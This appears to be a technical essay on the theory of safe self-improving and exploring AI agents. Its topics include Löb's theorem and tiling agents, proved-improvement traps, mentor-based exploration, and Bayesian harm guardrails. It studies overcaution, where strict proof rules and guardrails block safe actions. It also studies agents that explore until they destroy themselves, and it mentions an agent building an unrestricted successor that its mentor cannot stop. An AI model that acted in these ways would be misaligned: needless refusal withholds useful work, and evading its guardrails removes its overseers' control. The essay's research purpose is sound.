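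A sound proof can't be wrong if its axioms are true, so it doesn't use up an error budget. A Gödel machine could therefore accept any number of rewrites without becoming stricter. This is an important advantage for a program that will rewrite itself thousands of times, provided it can find the proofs.

### Proved improvements that make learning impossible

An agent can harm itself through rewrites that it has proved to be improvements, if the proofs cover only their immediate effects. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that changes itself whenever it can prove that the change raises its utility on its current evidence. The paper shows that a series of such changes can leave the agent unable to learn a task that it could have learned before.

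In their example, an agent learns to sort points on a line into two groups, according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each point. A polynomial of higher degree can change sign more often, so it can fit more complicated patterns. Suppose the agent has 20 training points and raises the degree by one whenever this improves its fit. By degree 19, it can fit any grouping of those points, even a random one. Its score on the training points is then perfect, but that is no evidence that it will sort new points correctly.

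VC dimension, a standard measure of a family of rules' capacity, is the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. Polynomials up to degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1. Wang and colleagues prove that the agent keeps its general guarantee of learning from enough examples if and only if all the rules it could ever reach, taken together, have a fixed limit on their capacity. Limiting each version of the agent separately isn't enough. An agent could hold only one rule at a time, the smallest possible capacity, and still fit random labels by choosing that rule from an unlimited supply after seeing the data.

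A Gödel machine with true axioms avoids this mistake because its target theorem covers later rewards as well as the present fit. Including later rewards also makes its proofs hard to find. An agent that uses easier proofs about its current score can prove every step correctly and still lose the ability to learn.

Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept a change to itself on two conditions, neither of which requires a proof about the future. The change must reduce the error on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new version must stay within a family of rules whose capacity has a fixed limit. An agent limited to polynomials of degree 4, for example, can never learn a pattern that changes sign six times, however clear the evidence. Designers can set a higher limit when they have more training examples, since a larger sample makes it harder for a complicated rule to fit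 by chance.

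## Agents that must prove their successors safe

A program that acts only on proof may rewrite itself into a new version that also acts only on proof. To approve the rewrite, the old version has to reason about proofs that the new version has yet to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the mathematics of AI safety. They found that the most obvious proof-based design does not "tile", meaning that an agent of that design will not approve a successor of the same design.

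### Löb's theorem

The agent in the paper has a goal G and a proof system T, a set of axioms and inference rules strong enough for basic arithmetic. It may take an action only if T proves that the action achieves G. One possible action is to build a second agent with the same goal, proof system and proof requirement.

Suppose the first agent, the parent, looks after a water tank, and G is that the tank never overflows. It wants to build a faster child to take over. There is a natural argument that this is safe:

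1. The child's code lets it open a valve only if T proves that opening the valve achieves G.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So if the child opens the valve, G is achieved.

The parent can establish the first step by inspecting the child's code. A person who trusts T will also accept the second step, but the parent has to prove it inside T. If □φ means "T proves φ", and φ is the statement "if the child opens the valve, G is achieved", then the parent must prove □φ → φ.

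By Löb's theorem, published in 1955, if T proves □φ → φ, where □φ means that φ is provable in T, then T proves φ. Therefore, unless the parent can already prove φ, it cannot show that a proof of φ would be reliable.

The proof uses a sentence L, constructed by Gödel's methods, that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". It also uses three facts about provability. If T proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. T can prove that □(x → y) and □x imply □y, and that □x implies □□x.

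1. By the construction of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. Because T proves this, it also proves □L → □(□L → φ).
3. It follows that □L → (□□L → □φ).
4. By the third fact, □L → □□L.
5. Steps 3 and 4 give □L → □φ.
6. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves □L → φ.
7. Step 6 is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
8. Hence T also proves □L.
9. Steps 6 and 8 give φ.

These steps work for any φ, so if T could prove □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every statement, including "0 = 1". *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the consequence for an agent that may depart from its default action only for one that is provably at least as good. T would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, so the agent could do anything.

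The parent could instead check each of the child's possible actions. For a good action, it might prove φ directly, but then it has already done the child's thinking, so there is little point in building a child that reasons better. For a harmful action, it would have to prove that the child will never take it. Unless something else in the child's code prevents the action, this requires proving that T contains no proof of a certain statement. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove, for any statement, that it contains no proof of that statement.

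If the child's proofs are limited in length, the question is decidable in principle, because the parent could check every proof the child might find. But an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of 100 symbols, far too many to check one by one. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem that applies to reasoners with limited memory and speed, not only to idealised machines.

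### What the obstacle costs

The Löbian obstacle differs from the general fact that some safe programs have no proof of safety. Those programs can be safe for reasons that no proof in T captures, but here the argument for safety is three lines long, and anyone who trusts T can follow it. The obstacle also affects every successor that relies on the same proof system as its parent, however simple the environment.

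This makes a failed proof uninformative. In the opening example, a failed proof raised the chance of harm from 1% to 2.5%, because the prover cleared most safe actions and no harmful ones. Here the proof fails whether or not the child is safe, so the chance of harm stays at 1%. With the same payoffs of +10 for a safe action and −200 for a harmful one, building the child is worth 7.90 on average. An agent under the strict rule refuses to build it and gives up all 7.90, compared with 1.96 per proposed action in the opening example.

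The simplest remedy is to give each child a weaker proof system than its parent's. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a child that uses T₆. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this allows only seven rewrites before the line reaches T₀. If each rewrite makes the agent 10% more productive, seven rewrites nearly double its output, while 50 would multiply it by 117.

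Designers could instead start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, since the axioms follow a simple pattern, and that might be enough for an agent that seldom rewrites itself. But in Fallenstein and Soares's model, even an agent that leaves its code unchanged must justify what its later self will do, so every decision can use up a level. At 1,000 decisions a second, a billion levels would last less than 12 days. Starting from an infinite level doesn't help either, because the first child must use a lower level, and every descending sequence of such levels is finite.

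The weaker systems also prove less. A Goodstein sequence is a series of whole numbers that usually grows enormously before it falls to zero. For each particular starting number, Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, proves that the sequence reaches zero, but it cannot prove the general statement that this happens for all starting numbers. The general statement becomes provable if we add axioms stating that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. A parent with those axioms could prove that a program for computing any Goodstein sequence always finishes, and so approve it, but a child without them could not.

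### Attempts to extend the chain

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an endless series of proof systems, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each proves that the next is sound. The obvious version fails. Raising every subscript in a T₀ proof by one turns it into a T₁ proof, and T₀ can therefore prove that T₁ proves everything T₀ does. Since T₀ also proves that T₁ is sound, it proves its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

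The repair attaches a condition to each axiom of trust. Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. An agent can check this mechanically for any given n, so it can always trust its next successor. But it cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, so it cannot raise the numbers in all its proofs.

The repaired systems are consistent if ZFC is. But T₀ can prove that if the condition held for every n, T₀ would be inconsistent. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that ZFC contains a contradiction. Mathematicians generally believe that ZFC does not. An agent using T₀ would expect a long enough search through the proofs of ZFC to find a contradiction, and might spend resources on the search.

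Parametric polymorphism, another approach in the paper, adds a symbol κ for a whole number whose value the agent doesn't know. If κ is greater than zero, the agent may trust a proof about κ after replacing κ with κ − 1. So when the child proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. The axioms are consistent with any value of κ, so a person outside the system can conclude that the agents stay safe for as many steps as desired. The agent can't reach that conclusion itself, and it is unclear what κ would mean to it. It can't find out how many steps remain, or what evidence would help answer that question.

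### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent's goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it will be in the same situation at the next step, with the same code. Its default action is to press, and it may wait only if it can prove that waiting is just as good.

If the agent is allowed to trust the proofs of its later selves, it can reason as follows:

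1. If I wait, then at the next step I will either press the button or have a proof that it will be pressed later.
2. Anything I prove at the next step is true.
3. So the button will be pressed even if I wait.
4. Waiting is therefore just as good as pressing now.

The agent waits, then goes through the same argument at every later step and waits again. Pressing at any step would have been worth 1, but the agent gets 0. It satisfies the proof rule throughout, because it has a proof before each decision to wait.

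The error is in the second line. A single system that trusts itself in this way is inconsistent, and an endless chain of systems has a related problem. Yudkowsky, in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, the theories have only nonstandard models. This means they are true only of number systems with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. Such a theory can prove that the button will be pressed at some step n even when the only n that fits is one of these extra numbers, which comes after every step that can actually occur.

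An agent that uses ZFC and does not trust itself cannot complete the argument. It has no proof that waiting is acceptable, so it takes its default action and presses the button. It could press the button even if its default were to wait, because pressing is worth 1, the most it can get, and it can therefore prove that pressing is at least as good as waiting. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and that any way round the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

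The paradox arises only if the agent has unlimited time and loses nothing by delaying. An agent with only ten steps must press the button at the tenth if it hasn't already, because it will have no later chance. And if pressing after t steps is worth 0.9^t, a consistent system with true axioms can never prove that waiting is as good as pressing now.

### Goals that an endless line of agents can pass on

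Some goals allow an endless chain of agents without false beliefs. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein describes a 2013 workshop result developed with Paul Christiano. The result keeps the condition about ZFC, but each system Tₙ proves only that the next system, Tₙ₊₁, is consistent, meaning that Tₙ₊₁ never proves a contradiction. All the axioms of these systems are true if ZFC is consistent.

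Consistency is enough for goals of the form "this never happens". Suppose the child proves that the tank never overflows, but the tank would overflow at 3 p.m. If a computer can run the agent's world model, a finite calculation up to 3 p.m. would prove the overflow. The child's system would then prove both that the tank overflows and that it doesn't. Since the parent can prove that the child's system is consistent, it can conclude that the tank never overflows.

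Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world". Each system in the chain can still prove slightly more than the next, including that the next is consistent. But the systems' proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of mathematical strength, stops decreasing after finitely many steps. The agents can therefore keep creating successors forever without a growing loss of ability.

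The method would work for "someone presses the button by noon on Friday", but it does not work for "someone eventually presses the button", because no finite calculation can show that nobody ever will. Many safety conditions prohibit something at every moment, so an agent that has to prove only safety may be able to approve an endless line of successors, but an agent that has to prove eventual success at an open-ended task cannot use the same argument.

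Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that compare expected utilities, if later rewards count for less and their total has a known limit. If a proposed action is worse than the default, a calculation over a long enough finite period will show it, because the rewards after that period are too small to make up the difference. This removes the obstacle for many ordinary goals, but the agent still needs a correct world model and enough time to find each proof.

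### How certain an agent must be about each change

The case for demanding proof at every rewrite rests on how small risks add up over a very long series. If each of a billion changes has a one-in-a-billion chance of a serious error, and the errors are independent, the chance of no error at all is

(1 − 10^−9)^(10^9) ≈ 37%

A 99% chance of no error would require an error rate of about one in 100 billion per change, which no practical amount of testing could establish. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they defend its use on source code. They expect self-improving systems to use some form of it whenever they need very high confidence in a property of a later version.

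The 37% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. With only 80 rounds, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, an error rate of about one in 8,000 per change would give a 99% chance of no error. Errors may also be correctable, as they were in that run, because its archive kept the earlier versions. And errors may not be independent. If the one-in-a-billion chance comes entirely from a flaw that all the changes share, such as a bug in the checker, the risk for the whole series is still one in a billion.

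Critics object that people predict their own future behaviour well enough despite Löb's theorem, and that engineers routinely prove facts about programs although no general method can decide all such facts. These examples show that agents can do useful work without proving their own proof system sound. But neither involves near-certainty about a long line of successors. People often mispredict what they will do, and engineers who verify a program trust the proof system for reasons outside it.

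A self-modifying system may need only that outside trust. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes programs that can change the interpreter that runs them, but only if each change comes with a proof. A language model or a person proposes the change and its proof, and a small program, the Lean kernel, checks the proof. In the paper's main example, every change must preserve the results of existing programs. The system accepts a change that lets a number be used as a function that multiplies, so that applying 2 to 3 and 4 gives 24, while 1 + 2 still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

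The rules for accepting changes can also change, but only if a gate one level up approves. The proofs concern particular changes to the interpreter, and the designers simply trust the kernel, so the system doesn't have to prove that its own proofs are reliable. But it cannot replace the kernel on its own authority. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection, which covers systems that reason about their own soundness, among the open questions. Other researchers suggest a similar compromise in which the learning algorithm stays fixed and only what it learns can change.

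### Agents that rely on probabilities

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. Suppose an agent accepts any statement it considers at least 99% likely. In the proof above, step 5 combines L with the claim that the agent accepts L. If the agent gives each a probability of 99%, it may give their joint consequence only 98%, which is below the threshold, so step 6 no longer follows.

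This blocks the usual proof, though another might have existed. A commenter on Armstrong's *Probabilistic Löb theorem* pointed out that Christiano and colleagues had proved that some coherent probability assignments violate the probabilistic version of the theorem. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* concludes that there is no Löbian obstacle to probabilistic self-trust. The drawback it notes is that agents that can prove facts about each other's code can use Löb's theorem to establish cooperation, but this method doesn't transfer directly to probabilities.

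Avoiding this obstacle is not enough to produce a working agent. When Yudkowsky announced Christiano's result in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, he wrote that the problem would remain open until someone had a version that a computer could run and had shown step by step how a self-modifying agent would use it. Fallenstein and Soares add that Christiano's system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

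In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximise expected utility and need no proof before they act. They prove tiling results, which concern when such an agent would have no reason to modify itself. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Under this theory, an agent should take whatever action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

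In a standard example, a perfect predictor of the agent tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor gives the agent $100 if it would have paid on heads. Paying on heads earns an average of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. An agent that considers only its present situation refuses to pay once it sees heads, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself to pay. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

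In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy in advance, with an action for every possible observation. If outcomes depend only on what the agent does, not on how it decides, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because any policy that includes a self-modification has the same value as one that produces the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in one enormous calculation and never has to trust a later self.

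The other version chooses each action separately, and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, it will press red, although green twice is the better policy. Such an agent could gain by rewriting itself. Demski and colleagues prove that it has no strict preference for doing so under five assumptions:

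- Each self-modification changes only one other decision and cannot force further modifications.
- Forcing a decision in advance has the same value as making that decision freely.
- The agent expects its later choice of the best action to be worth at least as much as the best specific action it could name now.
- The action that looks best in one situation is still best when the agent considers it together with its action in another.
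- The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule, though it need not know which actions the rule will select.

The third assumption is the most demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Suppose an agent now values a future action at 10, but expects its later self to get only 9 on average because that self sometimes makes mistakes. The agent would then gain 1 by forcing the action in advance. The proofs, which Demski and colleagues call sketches, also assume that the agent can reason consistently about its own expectations, and no practical system is known to do this.

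Even if all five assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that the agent does not want to change. An agent with harmful goals would keep them, just as one with safe goals would. The theorem also leaves out a common reason for rewriting a program, to reach the same decisions faster, because its assumptions give no value to how an agent thinks. The result therefore suggests that a stable agent need not prove its successors safe, but it does not show how an agent could improve itself without proof.

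*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the third assumption. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, it can gain at most ε by modifying itself. In the example above, ε is 1. For an agent that learns from repeated decisions, the average error approaches zero under further conditions.

An agent whose average error approaches zero can still make serious errors. If it makes an error of size 1 at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, its average error falls towards zero, but it makes 20 such errors in the first million rounds. Someone who demands near-certainty because a single bad rewrite could be fatal would not accept a guarantee about the average. One of the further conditions is that the agent's beliefs about its choices in different situations are independent. Without this condition, an agent has to explore its environment to reach the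 best possible policy.

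## Exploring a world where some mistakes are permanent

Many agents start out knowing little about their environment and can learn some things about it only by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward after each action and searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns high rewards. Most of the theory assumes that the program can recover from any mistake, so it can try everything and keep what works. But a delivery robot that tests whether it can drive down a staircase may fall and be damaged beyond repair.

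Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They proved that in a dangerous environment, an agent that explores enough to guarantee the best possible long-run performance will eventually either destroy itself or become unable to destroy itself.

### What it means to be optimal in the long run

The agent's environment may be any that a computer could simulate. The value of a policy at a given moment is the average reward it can expect from then on, on a scale from 0 to 1, with earlier rewards counting for more. Let V be the value of the agent's own policy, and V* the highest value that any policy could have from the same moment. Two standards of optimality use the gap between them:

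- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V* − V approaches zero with probability 1, whichever of these environments it is in.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of V* − V over all steps so far approaches zero with probability 1.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which gives 1 point two-thirds of the time and the other one-third of the time. Researchers call this a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. Weak optimality allows the agent to return to the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on forever, because their share of all steps shrinks toward zero, but strong optimality does not.

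Neither standard penalises past mistakes, because V* is the best value the agent can still attain from its current position. If the robot is wrecked at the bottom of the stairs and no policy could earn it any reward, V and V* are both zero and the robot counts as optimal.

### Why an optimal agent tries everything

An event is accessible infinitely often if recognisable opportunities for it keep arising, and at each one the same course of action would cause the event with at least some minimum probability ε. The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no sequence of actions leads to near-maximal rewards forever. Under that assumption, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually either causes each event or loses access to it.

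The result concerns the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it has no way left to destroy itself, because an autopilot with no way to crash its aircraft cannot be flying it. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, since opportunities for destruction may continue if they become rare enough.

The proof imagines an environment in which a dangerous action eventually leads to paradise:

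1. Take any course of action, such as driving off a loading dock, and any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent follows that course there only five times in its life.
2. Some computable environment is identical to the real one until the sixth time, and then pays the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes the sixth attempt, so its experience and behaviour are the same in both environments.
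4. In the imagined environment, the agent keeps passing up a value of 1 while its own value stays lower. It is therefore not optimal there, although the definition requires it to be optimal in every computable environment.
5. So the agent must follow every such course of action infinitely often.
6. If each attempt destroys it with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero.

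The theorem sets no deadline, so an optimal agent could put off a dangerous experiment for a billion years. It also assumes that the agent must succeed in every computable environment. If designers rule out environments where driving off the loading dock leads to a huge reward, the agent no longer has a reason to try it.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose a different agent, Mentee, which never explores on its own. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, who may be a person or a program that its designers trust. Mentee is more likely to do this when the expected information gain is higher, which measures how much watching the mentor would change Mentee's beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy. The rest of the time, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward.

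Mentee has two guarantees. The probability that it defers to the mentor approaches zero, because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. In the limit, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's.

In return, Mentee gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy. If the mentor never tries a better method, Mentee may never discover it. Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor, but it isn't guaranteed to be safe overall, because it can still enter a trap by mistake while pursuing reward.

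Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps where an agent lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, and handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. This was an easy test of safety because the mentor knew where every trap was.

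### What an agent loses by never experimenting

An agent that stops exploring may settle for a poor policy. In another example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's.

At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the chance that the action will never give a reward rises to 99%, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent then has no reason to try again, so it will never find out if the action starts giving rewards at step 5,000.

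Here the agent stopped for good reasons, but a bad prior can also make an agent stop. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic" prior under which any departure from a chosen policy probably leads to zero reward forever. In one version, the agent gives this a probability of 91%, so it values departing at no more than 0.091. As long as the chosen policy is worth more than 0.1, the agent follows it, even if another policy would earn nearly 1. Experience never corrects the belief, because an agent that always follows the policy sees the same things whether or not the belief is true.

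The strict proof rule can trap an agent even if it has no false beliefs. Suppose the agent could prove an action safe only with evidence it would get by taking that action. The rule forbids the action, so the agent never gets the evidence.

Agents that always take the action that looks best so far have a similar problem. Suppose one arm gives 1 point 70% of the time, another gives 1 point 50% of the time, and the agent starts with one sample of each. There is a 15% chance that the better arm gives 0 and the worse arm gives 1. The agent then pulls the worse arm forever, because that arm's average never falls to 0, the better arm's average. Averaged over all possible starting samples, this mistake loses the agent 0.03 points per step for as long as it runs.

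In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out when this can happen for any finite list of possible worlds. The agent risks getting stuck if the list contains a "decoy", a world in which an inferior arm pays the same as in the real world but is the best arm available. If the agent knows that the two arms' average payoffs add up to 1, there is no decoy, because pulling one arm reveals the value of the other.

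An agent under the strict rule can escape in the same way if its world model connects permitted actions to forbidden ones. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent that uses statistical confidence bounds to certify states as safe, moves only among those states, and adds new ones as it learns. Its final policy is nearly as good as the best policy restricted to the safe space, so the comparison leaves out any high rewards outside that space.

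### An example with one possibly fatal arm

Suppose an agent has a proof that arm A is safe, and A pays 1 point a day. Arm B pays 2 points a day if it is good, but there is a 40% chance that it is fatal. In that case the first pull destroys the agent, which earns nothing and does damage worth 20 points. The agent has T days, and three policies are available:

- Under the strict proof rule, it pulls A every day and earns T.
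- If it tries B on the first day, it earns 2T with probability 60% and loses 20 with probability 40%, for an average of 1.2T − 8.
- It can pay a mentor 10 points to say whether B is good, and follow the advice. If the mentor is right with probability m, this earns (0.6 + m)T − 8(1 − m) − 10 on average.

| Days | Strict proof rule | Try B at once | Mentor right 90% of the time | Mentor right 60% of the time |
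|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 4.2 | −1.2 |
| 30 | 30 | 28 | 34.2 | 22.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 112 | 139.2 | 106.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,192 | 1,489.2 | 1,186.8 |

With only ten days, the strict rule is best because there is too little time for the gains from B to make up for the risk or the mentor's fee. Consulting the better mentor is worthwhile if the agent has at least 22 days, and trying B without advice beats the strict rule if it has more than 40. Over 1,000 days, the strict agent is certain to earn 1,000 points, although there is a 60% chance that B would have earned it 2,000. An agent that tries B without advice earns more on average but has a 40% chance of being destroyed on the first day.

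Asking the weaker mentor is never worthwhile, because it deducts 10 points and the advice improves on trying B at once by only 4.8 points on average, whatever the horizon.

The value of information is the expected gain from learning a fact before deciding. A free and perfectly reliable answer about B would raise average earnings over 1,000 days to 1,600 points, which is 408 more than the best uninformed policy earns and 600 more than the strict rule earns. Over ten days the answer is worth only 6 points, less than the mentor charges.

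A longer horizon doesn't always favour experiments. If the chance that B is fatal is 60%, trying it averages 0.8T − 12, which falls further behind the strict rule with each added day. The better mentor is still worth consulting if the agent has more than about 37 days.

The strict rule can also work with a mentor, if the default action is to ask a person who may then pull B. In this example B is fatal on the first pull or not at all, so one safe pull by the mentor proves that the agent can use it safely. The agent is locked in permanently only if nobody else can gather the evidence.

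### A cautious bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that, instead of requiring proof, blocks an action if a cautious upper bound on its probability of harm is above a threshold C.

The guardrail has a list of theories about the world. Each theory predicts what the agent will observe and gives every action a probability of harm. The guardrail starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it by Bayes' rule to get a posterior. It then ranks the theories by posterior, and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

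true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

This works because the true theory generates the data, so the chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, the guardrail keeps the true theory, and the maximum risk among the theories it keeps cannot be lower than the true risk.

The bound assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, that the guardrail can calculate the posteriors exactly, and that each theory can express harm as an event that either happens or doesn't. The observations may depend on one another and on the agent's own actions. If they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the theories are distinct, a simpler bound uses only the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. That bound holds after enough observations,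 but the theorem doesn't specify how many are needed.

Taking the maximum makes the guardrail reject safe actions. Suppose three theories have posteriors of 90%, 8% and 2%, and an action's probability of harm under them is 0.1%, 1% and 60%. The weighted average is about 1.4%. With α at 1%, the guardrail keeps all three theories, so the bound is 60%. If C is 5%, the guardrail blocks the action, although there is a 98% chance that the true risk is 1% or less.

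A longer list of theories makes the problem worse. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a required confidence of 95%, α must be below about 0.00005. The guardrail then has to keep every theory with a posterior probability above about 1 in 20,000, and a single alarming one is enough to block an action. A blocked action produces no observations, so the alarming theory may also keep its posterior probability, much as the dogmatic prior does.

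If safe and harmful actions look alike, a guard must block some safe ones to meet any limit on harm. *G-CARB* (2026) considers a harmful action and a matched harmless one, where a share p of runs would end in harm without a guard. To keep average harm at or below a limit b, the guard must block the harmless action with probability at least 1 − b/p. If p is 10% and b is 1%, it must block the harmless action at least 90% of the time.

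### Harm and reward in the exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the arm's average reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists corresponds to a theory. The bandit explodes and ends the episode if a single reward exceeds a limit, set at about the average reward of the best arm. An episode also ends after 25 steps, or when the guardrail rejects every arm.

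Across 10,000 episodes per setting, the guardrails differed as follows:

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true probability of harm | Almost none at low C, many at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average over theories |
| Uses the average over theories | None at low C, frequent at higher C | Generally lower than with the true probability |
| Cautious bound, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every arm |
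| Cautious bound, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then lower at C = 0.1 |
| Simpler bound for independent data | Few | Low |

Even a guardrail that is given the true risk cannot prevent explosions if C is too high. For example, a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

At intermediate values of α, the cautious bound performed much like the average over theories, sometimes with more reward and more explosions and sometimes with less of both. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious bound to an ordinary probability estimate, except where a guarantee is worth a large loss of reward. The test was hard because the arms with the highest rewards were also the most likely to explode.

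The bound overestimated the true risk far more often than the theorem required, even for α above about 0.001, where the theorem gives no guarantee in this setting. But when α was large, the bound usually underestimated the risk of arms whose true risk was 50%. The overestimates came mostly from less dangerous arms, where overestimating the risk is least useful.

### New guardrails and mentors in 2025 and 2026

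In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) study whether the predictor behind a guardrail could itself be dangerous. They argue that a predictor trained only to explain a fixed set of data, with no reward for the effects of its answers, is unlikely to develop goals of its own. Under assumptions about training, they prove a limit on the probability that training produces a predictor that systematically understates harm. The result does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it leaves the problem of excess caution open.

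Their guardrail withholds an answer if the log-odds of harm from releasing it are too far above the log-odds of harm from abstaining. This accounts for the harm that doing nothing can cause. But a difference in log-odds reflects the relative change in risk, so a threshold of 1 blocks both an action that raises the risk from 1% to 3% and one that raises it from one in a billion to three in a billion.

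The 2024 paper suggested that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might limit excess caution. It cited *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which describes an agent that chooses the policy with the best worst case across the world models it considers most probable. Such an agent explores too little by itself, so it sometimes defers to a mentor.

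*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies that design and gives a rate at which the agent learns. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, so after a long run of good rewards it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below, and at random times so that the agent can learn.

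The agent does almost as well as its best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, or about 10,000 in a million if constants are ignored. But it depends on its mentors for a long time. If each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the theorem's random handovers to mentors still take up about 19% of steps after a million steps, and about 3% after a billion.

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that if L is large enough, the agent never causes a given event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event. Because the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, this protection can also stop it from achieving good things that no mentor could. The agent might also build a successor without these restrictions, which a mentor may be unable to stop. The idealised agent is not computable, and nobody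 has yet tested an approximation.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in the worst case an agent must keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can ask less and less often if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and advice for one situation also works in similar ones.

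*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent's average shortfall against its mentor approaches zero, but slowly if situations differ in many features. With n features, the bound on this shortfall after T steps shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, this factor is 0.03 for one feature and 0.53 for ten after a million steps.

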